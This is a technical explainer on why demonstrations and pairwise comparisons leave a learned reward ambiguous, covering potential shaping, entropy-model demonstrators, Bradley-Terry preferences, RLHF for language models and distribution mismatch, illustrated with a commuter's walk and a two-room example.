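# Ambiguity and distribution mismatch in inverse and preference-based reinforcement learning

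## Learning a reward from demonstrations or comparisons

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise the total of a numerical score, the reward, over time. The rules of a board game are enough to define a reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula for driving well in traffic or answering a question politely. Two families of methods therefore infer the reward from people. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations, which are records of somebody doing the task. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two attempts. Both then train the agent to maximise the inferred reward.

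This plan has two problems. Many different rewards fit the same data, and the trained agent ends up in situations about which the data contain little or nothing. The example of a short walk introduces most of the terms needed to explain both.

### A walk to work

A commuter can walk to her office by the main road or by a path along the river. The path is pleasant, but it is under water one morning in five, and she finds out only when she reaches it.

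The usual formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each transition and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Here the states are home, main road, dry path, flooded path and office. At home the commuter can choose "road" or "path"; everywhere else she just walks on. "Road" always leads to the main road, while "path" leads to the dry path with probability 0.8 and to the flooded path with probability 0.2. The office is a terminal state, where nothing further happens and no more reward accrues.

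Suppose that her first step is worth 1 on the road, 3 on the dry path and −10 on the flooded one, and that arriving at the office is worth 10. These numbers are the target reward, the reward function that she actually has and that an outsider would like to know. The discount rate makes later rewards count for less; take $\gamma = 0.9$. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards,

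$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

| Walk | First step | Arrival | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 1 | 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Dry path | 3 | 10 | 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 |
| Flooded path | −10 | 10 | −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1 |

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always take the road" earns 10, and "Always take the path" earns 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × (−1) = 9.4 on average, so the road policy is optimal. A policy's regret is how much less target reward it earns on average than the optimal policy. The path policy has a regret of 0.6, and a commuter who tosses a coin each morning to choose between them has a regret of 0.3.

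The visitation distribution records how often a policy reaches each state and action. The coin-tosser takes the main road on 50% of mornings, the dry path on 40% and the flooded path on 10%. The reward affects a policy's expected return only through these frequencies. For the path policy, the expected return is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−10) + 0.9 × 10, which is again 9.4. A mistake about the flooded path's reward therefore doesn't change the expected return calculated for a policy that always takes the road, and its effect on other policies grows with how often they take the flooded path.

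### From demonstrations to a reward

An observer watches the commuter for a year without knowing her reward. He knows the map and the odds of flooding, and he sees her take the road every morning. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring her reward from what he sees. To do this, he needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward produces their actions. The simplest is that she acts optimally.

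He could also copy the policy without learning the reward, but the reward should still apply when circumstances change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this with a point the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976, that people's decision rules change when their environment does, so a pattern fitted to old behaviour predicts badly under new conditions. If the town builds a boardwalk that ends the flooding, our commuter will switch to the path, since 12 is more than 10, but a copy of her old policy would keep taking the road.

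The question goes back to control theory. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, started from an optimal policy and the constraints of the problem and asked which criterion would lead to that policy. They solved some simple cases. A year later Kalman gave the question the form that later writers cite, which is to find all the performance measures for which a given control law is optimal. He answered it completely for linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control variable. A stable control law is optimal for some such cost if and only if its return difference, a measure of its feedback, has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. Some stable controllers therefore minimise no cost of this kind. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) accordingly treats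 whether a feedback law minimises any cost as a separate sub-problem, to be settled before asking which cost it minimises.

Economists studied related questions in the 1970s, when they tried to recover people's utility functions from their choices. In machine learning, the usual starting point is a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell. According to Cao and his co-authors, Russell had already observed that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough to identify a single reward. One of their examples is a reward that is the same everywhere, which makes every action optimal and therefore explains any behaviour.

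Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and gave three methods for finding a reward. Two assume that the observer knows the whole policy, and the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories. In every case, a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. To choose among these rewards, they used a heuristic that selects the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. Linear programming can find this reward efficiently, but nothing in the commuter's walks guarantees that it is her reward.

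*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used inverse reinforcement learning to learn a task from an expert. Its example was driving, where it is hard to state exactly how to trade off competing goals. The paper assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features.

### From comparisons to a reward

Demonstrations require somebody who can do the task. Few people can do a backflip, and nobody can demonstrate the gait of a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body, but most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore trained agents on human comparisons. Judges watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and either chose the better clip, declared a tie or declined to compare. The agents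 learned most of the tasks with between fifteen minutes and five hours of a person's time, and with judgements on less than 1% of what they did.

To get from choices to a reward, the method again needs a behavioural model. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two trajectories with returns $G_1$ and $G_2$, it puts the probability that the judge prefers the first at

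$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1} + e^{G_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_1 - G_2)}}.$$

Equivalently, the log-odds of the choice equal the difference in returns. A dry walk along the river has a return of 12 and a walk along the road has a return of 10, so the commuter would say she prefers the river walk with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. Fitting uses the formula in reverse to estimate the difference in returns from her choices. If she prefers the river walk in 88 of 100 comparisons, the estimate is $\ln(88/12)$, or about 2. Christiano and his co-authors point out that chess ratings work on the same principle, since the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of the probability that one beats the other.

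*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from the theory of discrete choice. The derivation assumes that a judge perceives the value of each option with a random error added, and picks the option whose perceived value is larger. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the formula follows exactly. Real judges may not behave as the formula predicts. Because it gives every option a single number, it rules out stable cycles, in which a judge tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also predicts that the error rate approaches zero as the difference in value grows. For the road and the flooded path, which differ by 11, the predicted rate is under two in a hundred thousand. Christiano and his colleagues found that unrealistic and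 assumed instead that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the probability of choosing the better option from rising above 0.95.

In their set-up, three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted and improved against the current learned reward. The software sent the judge pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour, so the judge kept seeing new behaviour as it emerged. A neural network refitted the learned reward to all the comparisons so far.

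### The two-stage procedure for language models

For language models, the common recipe separates these steps. The policy is the model itself, which turns a prompt $x$ into a probability distribution over responses $y$. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, treat the whole response as a single action, so its return is one reward, $r(x, y)$. They credit the common recipe, generally called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to Ouyang and colleagues (2022).

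Before the recipe starts, developers train the model to predict text and then to imitate responses that experts wrote. The result is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Next they collect comparisons. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response advises a polite acknowledgement with a reasonable explanation, and the other advises telling the professor that you were busy. The judge prefers the polite one.

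In the first stage the developers fit a reward model $\hat r$, a neural network that gives a number to any prompt and response. They choose it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \ln \frac{e^{r(x, y^+)}}{e^{r(x, y^+)} + e^{r(x, y^-)}},$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one.

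In the second stage the policy generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\hat r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

on average over the prompts. The last term is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference policy. Its measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over responses that the new policy produces. Suppose that the reference policy gives the polite and the brusque answer with probability 0.5 each, and that the reward model scores them 2 and 0. Moving to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the expected score from 1 to 1.8. The divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, about 0.37. With $\beta = 0.1$ the charge is 0.037 and the move is well worth making; with $\beta = 5$ the charge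 is 1.84, more than the gain.

The procedure includes this penalty because the developers gathered a fixed set of comparisons before the second stage began, and the policy then spends that stage producing responses that no judge has seen. Song and colleagues describe the penalty as the usual guard against over-optimising a reward model of this kind.

### Ambiguity and distribution mismatch

The first of the two problems is ambiguity, which means that several rewards fit the data equally well even when the data are unlimited. In an environment where every state keeps recurring, an observer can count how often each action follows each state, and Cao and colleagues note that these frequencies converge to the demonstrator's policy. Unlimited demonstrations therefore reveal the full policy but nothing more. Skalse and colleagues point out that if two rewards lead to the same policy, no amount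 of demonstration can tell them apart. For example, a commuter who dreads wet feet and one who dislikes the river in all weathers make the same walks. Comparisons are also ambiguous. Adding 100 to the return of every walk leaves each Bradley-Terry probability unchanged, because the formula contains only differences in return. Christiano and his co-authors normalized their learned reward to an average of zero because their data did not determine its level.

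Distribution mismatch is a difference between the distribution of the training data and the visitation distribution of the learned policy. Suppose all the comparisons date from a dry summer. The judge has compared many road walks with many dry river walks, and the learned reward is exactly right for both. The learned reward also assigns a value to the flooded path. If it is based on the feature "beside the river", that value will be 3, the same as for the dry path. Under this reward the path earns 12 every time, so the trained policy takes it every day. When the weather returns to normal, one walk in five goes through water. The learned return is still 12, but the target return is 9.4 and the regret is 0.6.

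More summer comparisons would fix neither problem. A few dozen comparisons that include flooded walks would correct the value of the flooded path, and a policy that kept to the road would make the error harmless. Neither measure would remove the free constant of 100. But ambiguity does harm only when the rewards that fit the data lead to different choices, and here the road is the best choice with or without the constant.

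Ambiguity and distribution mismatch overlap where the data have no chance of including a situation. If it never floods while the judge is at work, no amount of data will determine the value of the flooded path, so the problem is both ambiguity and mismatch. If instead one recorded walk in a thousand is flooded, unlimited data would settle how the flooded path compares with the others. But 500 recorded walks will probably include at most one flooded walk, while the trained policy takes the flooded path on 20% of mornings. The usual measure of coverage, or how well the data include what the policy does, is the largest ratio between how often the policy does something and how often it appears in the data, which here is 200 to 1.

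## Why demonstrations do not determine one reward

Even with unlimited demonstrations, an observer cannot identify the demonstrator's reward. The observer learns very little about it if the demonstrator always takes a best action, and more if the demonstrator sometimes takes a worse one.

### A demonstrator who always acts optimally

Suppose a woman moves between two rooms, A and B. At every step she chooses which room to be in next, and she always ends up there. The discount rate is 0.9. She chooses B every time, whichever room she is in.

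Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make such a policy optimal when the reward depends only on the present state. Let $V(s)$ be the value of state $s$, meaning the expected return from $s$ onwards. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when she follows her policy, and $P_a$ the same matrix when she takes action $a$ everywhere. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, and therefore $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$. The policy is optimal if and only if she could never gain by taking some other action for one step and then going back to the policy. Her own action must lead, on average, to next states that are worth at least as much as those any alternative leads to:

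$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

This is one inequality for each state and each alternative action.

In the example, room B is worth $R(B)/(1-0.9)$, or $10R(B)$, because she stays there forever. Room A is worth $R(A) + 0.9 \times 10R(B)$. The inequality requires B to be worth at least as much as A, which simplifies to $R(B) \ge R(A)$. A reward of 0 in A and 1 in B satisfies this, as do 0 and 1000, or −100 and −99. Zero in both rooms also works, as it does in every environment, because it makes the left-hand side zero. If $R(A)$ is plotted against $R(B)$, the compatible rewards fill half the plane, and watching her for longer will not shrink that region.

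It is natural to object that somebody with no preference would hardly choose B every single time. Skalse and colleagues build this objection into an assumption. They suppose that the demonstrator takes every optimal action with some positive probability, so an action that she never takes must be strictly worse. They also let the reward depend on the action and on the next state. Their Theorem 3.2 proves that a reward $R$ then fits the policy if and only if there is some function $\Psi$ of the state with

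$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Psi(s')\right] \le \Psi(s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

and with equality for exactly the actions she uses. The function $\Psi$ turns out to be the optimal value function under $R$. Read backwards, the condition is a recipe for making compatible rewards. Choose any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state, set the average reward of each action she uses so that the two sides are equal, and give every other action any smaller average reward.

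The assumption rules out the all-zero reward but little else. In the two-room example, it removes only the edge of the half-plane, where $R(A) = R(B)$, so a reward of 0 in A and 0.001 in B is still allowed. Skalse and colleagues concede that the assumption is demanding. They argue that if it is false, it does little harm when the aim is to compute a policy, because the learned reward may treat some good actions as bad but won't make a bad action optimal.

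### Potential shaping

Compatible rewards can differ by more than the size of a preference. They can also place the reward at quite different steps. Potential shaping is the standard way to construct such cases. Assign any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, its potential, with zero for terminal states, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Cao and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with showing that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every Markov decision process. The proof is short. Along a trajectory $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the added terms sum to

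$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \cdots$$

The sum telescopes: $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$, and so on. After $n$ steps only $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains. The first of these terms shrinks to zero, since $\gamma$ is below 1 and a finite set of states has a largest potential. The new return is therefore

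$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every trajectory from a given starting state loses the same amount of return, so the ranking of policies does not change, including which one is best. This holds in every environment because the argument does not depend on transition probabilities.

If the flooded path in the commuter example has a potential of 20 and everything else has a potential of zero, the reward for stepping onto that path changes from −10 to −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8, which is more than the 3 the commuter gets for the dry path. The reward for arriving at the office from the flooded path changes from 10 to 10 − 20 = −10. The return for the whole walk is still 8 + 0.9 × (−10) = −1. An observer who inferred this reward might conclude that she enjoys wading and hates arriving at work, and none of her choices would contradict him.

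### A demonstrator who acts with some randomness

Real people vary what they do. Cao and colleagues analyse a common behavioural model in which the demonstrator values variety for its own sake. She chooses her policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t) - \lambda \ln \pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\right].$$

The quantity $-\ln \pi(a|s)$ is large for actions she seldom takes. Its average over her actions is the entropy of her policy in that state, which is highest when she spreads her choices evenly. The entropy weight $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. Write $V(s)$ for the value of a state, now including the entropy bonuses, and $Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ for the value of taking action $a$ now and carrying on as usual. Her best policy is then

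$$\pi(a|s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda}.$$

This demonstrator takes every action some of the time, and better actions more often. Her behavior approaches that of the optimal demonstrator as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and she chooses almost evenly among actions when $\lambda$ is large.

Her lapses help the observer infer her reward. The log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their $Q$ values divided by $\lambda$. If $\lambda = 1$ and the woman in the two rooms chooses B with probability 0.8, then going to B is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more to her than going to A. Someone who chose B every time would reveal only that B was no worse than A. The scale of the reward also affects her choices. Suppose that the reward for going to B is 1.39 higher than the reward for going to A from either room. Doubling both rewards would raise her probability of choosing B from 0.8 to about 0.94,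 but it would not change an optimal demonstrator's behavior.

But $Q$ lumps together what the action pays now and what the next state is worth later, and her choices reveal only differences in the total. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues describes exactly what this leaves open. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward makes that policy optimal and $v$ its value function:

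$$R(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

There cannot be more than one, because taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi$ and solving for $R$ gives this expression. It remains to check that the reward really produces the value function $v$ and not some other one. Let $V$ be the value function that it does produce, and let $g(s) = (V(s) - v(s))/\lambda$. Putting the reward into the equation for $V$ gives

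$$e^{g(s)} = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, e^{\gamma\, \mathbb{E}[g(s')]}.$$

The right-hand side is an average, so at the state where $g$ is largest it can't exceed $e^{\gamma \max g}$. This gives $\max g \le \gamma \max g$, and since $\gamma$ is below 1, the maximum is zero or less. The same reasoning shows that the minimum is zero or more, so $g$ is zero everywhere and $V = v$.

The demonstrations give no information about $v$. Cao and colleagues support this by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent ones because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one for each state.

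The two rooms have four rewards and two free numbers. Keep the discount rate at 0.9 and $\lambda$ at 1, and let her choose B with probability 0.8 from either room. Since ln 0.8 is −0.22 and ln 0.2 is −1.61, the formula gives these rewards for two different choices of $v$:

| Move | $v(A) = 0$, $v(B) = 0$ | $v(A) = 0$, $v(B) = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| A to B | −0.22 | −0.22 − 9 = −9.22 |
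| B to A | −1.61 | −1.61 + 10 = 8.39 |
| B to B | −0.22 | −0.22 − 9 + 10 = 0.78 |

With $v = 0$ she likes going to B a little better, whichever room she is in. With $v(B) = 10$ she accepts a reward of −9.22 to get from A to B, although staying in A would give her −1.61, because she values being in B so much. In B, leaving gives an immediate reward of 8.39 and staying gives only 0.78, yet she mostly stays. This is because staying is worth 0.78 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.78 in total and leaving is worth 8.39 + 0 = 8.39, a difference of 1.39 again. The two columns describe very different people who behave identically, and only a change in their circumstances or discount rate could reveal the difference. The second column differs from the first by potential shaping, with a potential of −10 for room B.

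Cao and colleagues also showed this ambiguity in an experiment. They generated a random environment with ten states and five actions, and a random reward for it. They then gave an optimiser the exact transition probabilities and the exact policy for a discount rate of 0.95, which ruled out sampling error. The optimiser reduced its fitting error to nearly zero from each of six random starting points. The recovered policy had errors in the action probabilities on the order of 0.0001, but the recovered reward was wrong. By their count, the policy left 10 degrees of freedom in the reward's 50 values.

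Knowing the general form of the reward helps, but may not be enough to determine it. In a version of Kalman's problem with one state variable, linear dynamics, random noise and a quadratic reward, Cao and colleagues find that the three coefficients of a quadratic value function remain free.

Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state too, which adds another kind of freedom. When the commuter chooses the path, she gets 3 if it is dry, with probability 0.8, and −10 if it is flooded, with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.4. A commuter who gets −2 on the dry path and 10 on the flooded one also averages 0.4. The two have opposite preferences about the flood, but they make the same choices because they must choose before they know whether the path is under water. Skalse and colleagues use the term $S'$-redistribution for changes like this, which preserve the average reward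 for every state and action. They prove in Theorem 3.3 that a noisy demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to $S'$-redistribution and potential shaping. The theorem covers the entropy model and also "Boltzmann-rational" demonstrators, who favour better actions in the same way but rate each action as though they would act optimally afterwards.

All this assumes that the observer knows $\lambda$ and has the right behavioural model. An observer who doesn't know $\lambda$ can't tell a strong preference followed carelessly from a weak one followed carefully, because multiplying both $R$ and $\lambda$ by ten leaves the policy unchanged.

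### States that the demonstrator never visits

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy. In practice, the observer works from recorded trajectories, which show the demonstrator's actions only in the states visited.

A noisy demonstrator eventually takes every action, so she visits every state she can reach. Theorem 3.4 of Skalse and colleagues shows that observing her trajectories instead of her policy therefore adds only one ambiguity, which is that the reward can take any value on transitions that cannot be reached from the starting states.

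However, the theorem concerns unlimited data, and "sooner or later" can be a long time. Suppose that the commuter follows the entropy model with $\lambda = 1$ and can see from home whether the path is under water. A flooded walk has a return 11 below that of the road, so she would choose it on about one flooded morning in 60,000. An observer with a few years of records is therefore in much the same position as one watching an optimal demonstrator.

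An optimal demonstrator leaves far more open. The original commuter takes the main road every day, so her records contain neither the dry path nor the flooded one. Suppose that the observer somehow knows the rewards along the road, which give a return of 10. Let $d$ and $f$ be her rewards for stepping onto the dry and the flooded path, and $D$ and $F$ her rewards for arriving at the office from each. The fact that she never takes the path implies only that

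$$0.8\,(d + 0.9D) + 0.2\,(f + 0.9F) < 10.$$

That one inequality does not determine the four unknown numbers. For example, the reward for arriving by the path could be 1000, provided that the average reward for stepping onto it is less than −890.

Theorem 3.6 of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. Inside the region that the demonstrator never visits, the reward can be almost anything, and any action can be optimal. The only constraint is that the reward for entering the region must be low enough to offset any value inside, since otherwise entering would be optimal and she would have done it. If the river path had a fork, with one branch leading to the office and the other into the river, her demonstrations would be compatible with either branch being optimal.

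Reward ambiguity causes problems for any policy that enters a region the demonstrations don't cover, for example because of a detour, a mistake, or a different starting point. The learned reward there comes from the algorithm's assumptions rather than from the demonstrator.

Another commuter has the same rewards as the original one and also can't see the water from home, but she follows the entropy model with $\lambda = 1$. She takes the path on about 35% of mornings. From that frequency, the observer can calculate that the left-hand side of the inequality equals 9.4. He now has an equation instead of an inequality, but it still contains four unknowns.

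### The same result in econometrics

Economists had made this point nearly twenty years before Cao and his co-authors. In a field called dynamic discrete choice, they model repeated choices among a few options, such as whether to replace a bus engine. The person in these models always takes the best option, but each option's payoff includes a random shock that only she sees, so her choices look random to the researcher.

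Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that this model gives the same choice probabilities as the entropy model with $\lambda = 1$ if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale. No record of states and actions can therefore be used to tell whether somebody likes variety or reacts to hidden shocks. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with discovering that observed choices leave a potential for each state undetermined, and essentially nothing else. This is also the conclusion of Cao's theorem.

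*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), lists the problem among the basic challenges that the two fields share. Machine-learning researchers mostly want the reward in order to train an agent from expert demonstrations, while economists want it in order to predict what people will do under a policy that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of a study of Danish car taxes by Gillingham and colleagues. Denmark's tax on new cars had long been among the highest in the world and had hardly varied, so the researchers estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and then simulated lower taxes.

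Economists usually deal with the free numbers by assuming that they already know the reward of one action in every state. Kang shows that with such an anchor, the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount rate determine all the other rewards. He calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because a suitable reward still exists for any behaviour. That is correct for behaviour, but the recovered reward depends heavily on the anchor. If going to room A has a reward of 0 from either room, then going to B has a reward of 1.39 from either room. If staying put has a reward of 0 instead, then moving from A to B has a reward of 13.86, and moving back has a reward of −13.86. The woman's choices are the same in both cases, so only outside knowledge can justify one anchor over the other.

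### How algorithms choose one reward

Most algorithms return a single reward all the same, so they need some rule for choosing among the ones that fit.

Ng and Russell's heuristic is a maximum-margin method, which means it looks for the reward that gives the widest gap between the demonstrated policy and its alternatives. The rewards need limits, because otherwise multiplying them all by ten would multiply the margin by ten. If the limits are −1 and 1, the heuristic assigns −1 to room A and 1 to room B for the woman who always goes to B. Because it favours the largest difference the limits allow, it would assign the same rewards whether she slightly preferred B or couldn't bear A.

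Maximum-entropy methods look for the most random behaviour that matches chosen statistics of the demonstrations. Usually, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probabilities of its transitions. According to Cao and colleagues, this amounts to assuming that every state has the same value, meaning that the demonstrator is myopic and cares only about immediate reward. For the two rooms, that is the reward with $v = 0$. The rule favours explanations in which people do things because they like doing them over those in which they do them for what comes later.

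Some methods, such as adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, try to separate the reward from the potential. This method fits a function for each while training a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's. Kang shows that if transitions are deterministic and training succeeds completely, the two parts sum to $\ln \pi(a|s)$, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which an observer could estimate by counting the expert's actions in each state. The method splits this sum correctly only if the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the states meet a connectivity condition and appear in the data, and training reaches its exact equilibrium. Kang argues that the ambiguity returns if any of these conditions fails.

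Bayesian methods start from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible reward before seeing any data, and update it on the demonstrations. Among rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well, they favour those with higher prior probability. If the four rewards in the two rooms have independent, identical normal priors centred on zero, then with unlimited data the most probable set of values is the one with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit.

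The table gives the answers for the woman who chooses B 80% of the time. It omits maximum margin because the version described here assumes the demonstrator is optimal.

| Rule or assumption | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| Staying put pays nothing | 0 | 13.86 | −13.86 | 0 |
| Reward depends only on the present room, A pays 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
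| Normal prior centred on zero | −0.73 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.73 |

All four rewards produce the same behaviour, so any record of her movements is equally probable under each of them, and more observations cannot favour one over another. An algorithm that returns one of these rewards has added an assumption, and if its output matches her target reward, the match is due to that assumption.

In the Bayesian version, suppose the normal prior has a standard deviation of 5. Before any data, it makes the reward with $v = 0$ about 21 times as probable as the reward with $v(B) = 10$. After a million observed steps the ratio is still 21 to 1, because each step multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Reporting the whole distribution makes this ambiguity visible, since the spread in the free directions never falls to zero, while reporting only the most probable reward hides it.

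None of this counts against using selection rules to train an agent to imitate somebody. Ratliff and colleagues, who published a method called maximum margin planning in 2006, avoided the problem because, as Cao and colleagues note, they explicitly did not try to estimate the true reward.

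## Why comparisons do not determine one reward

Comparisons narrow down the reward more than demonstrations do. Watching the commuter take the road every day shows only that the path is no better. If a judge compares walks many times and answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, the answers also show how much better one walk is than another. But each answer depends only on the difference between two returns, and parts of a reward can change without affecting any difference the judge was asked about.

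### Which differences the data fix

The log-odds of a judge's choices between two walks give the difference in their returns. An observer can also add these differences along a chain of comparisons, however long, to compare walks that the judge has never compared directly. If the judge prefers the dry river walk to the road with probability 0.88, and the road to a walk past the bus depot with probability 0.95, the differences are about 2 and 3. The river walk's return is therefore about 5 higher than the depot walk's, and the model predicts that the judge would choose the river walk over the depot walk 99.3% of the time.

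Two options belong to the same group if a chain of comparisons connects them. Unlimited data determine every difference in return within a group but none between groups. Compared options are always in the same group, so adding the same number to the return of every option in one group changes neither the compared differences nor the choice probabilities. Each group therefore has its own free constant. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes a single shift of the reward as the only freedom in ordinary preference-based learning. For returns, that is right only if the comparisons connect every option to every other, directly or through a chain.

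Comparisons do not determine one reward in the usual recipe for language models, because the judge compares two responses to the same prompt. If a reward $r(x,y)$ fits the data, so does $r(x,y) + f(x)$ for any function $f$ of the prompt. A reward model might give 3 to an excellent reply to the professor and 7 to a poor answer about income tax, and the comparisons would provide no evidence for or against this. Having the judge rank several responses at once doesn't help. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but every pair is still for the same prompt. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that their analysis also works when the options come from different prompts. Such comparisons would link the rewards for different prompts, but the judge would have to decide whether a good email is better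 than a mediocre tax answer. There is little reason to ask her to do this, since a language model doesn't choose its prompts.

The policy chooses among responses to the same prompt, so an offset that the comparisons leave undetermined matters more there. Suppose the judge has compared two polite replies to the professor with each other, and two brusque ones, but never a polite reply with a brusque one. Adding 5 to the reward of both brusque replies fits the comparisons equally well, but it makes the trained policy mostly brusque instead of mostly polite.

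A real reward model doesn't treat each response as a separate unknown, so it will give the polite and brusque replies some relative score even without a comparison between them. Zhu and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let $v_i$ be the difference between the feature lists of the two options in comparison $i$, $\theta^\star$ the true weights and $\hat\theta$ the fitted ones. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, they show that with probability at least $1-\delta$

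$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big((\hat\theta - \theta^\star)\cdot v_i\big)^2} \ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $n$. The left-hand side is the typical error in the predicted difference between two options, averaged over the pairs that the judge compared. If the features are politeness and length, and the compared replies differ only in length, then every $v_i$ has a zero for politeness. An error in the politeness weight, however large, adds nothing to the left-hand side. A modest number of comparisons between polite and brusque replies, to this or any other prompt, would settle the weight for all prompts, provided that the reward really is a weighted sum of those features.

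### How a return divides among its steps

When the options are trajectories, a judge's choice depends on their total returns, so it cannot determine how reward is divided among the steps. Potential shaping changes this division. If every starting state has the same potential $k$, shaping lowers all returns by $k$, so the differences between them stay the same.

Theorem 3.9 of Skalse and colleagues proves that nothing else is free. Let a judge with Bradley-Terry noise compare whole trajectories that begin in the environment's starting states. With unlimited data, $R'$ fits as well as $R$ if and only if there is a potential $\Phi$ with

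$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s), \qquad \Phi(s_0) = k \text{ for every starting state } s_0,$$

on every transition that the agent can reach. On the rest, $R'$ can take any value.

The proof that the difference must be potential shaping is neat. Write $G$ and $G'$ for the returns under $R$ and $R'$. Comparing every trajectory with one reference trajectory recovers all the returns up to a constant, so $G - G'$ must equal the same $k$ for every whole trajectory. Now take any reachable state $s$, a way of getting there in $n$ steps, $\zeta$, and any continuation $\xi$. The whole trajectory has return $G(\zeta) + \gamma^n G(\xi)$, which gives

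$$G(\xi) - G'(\xi) = \frac{k - G(\zeta) + G'(\zeta)}{\gamma^n}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $\xi$, so the return of every continuation from $s$ differs between the two rewards by the same amount, the potential of $s$.

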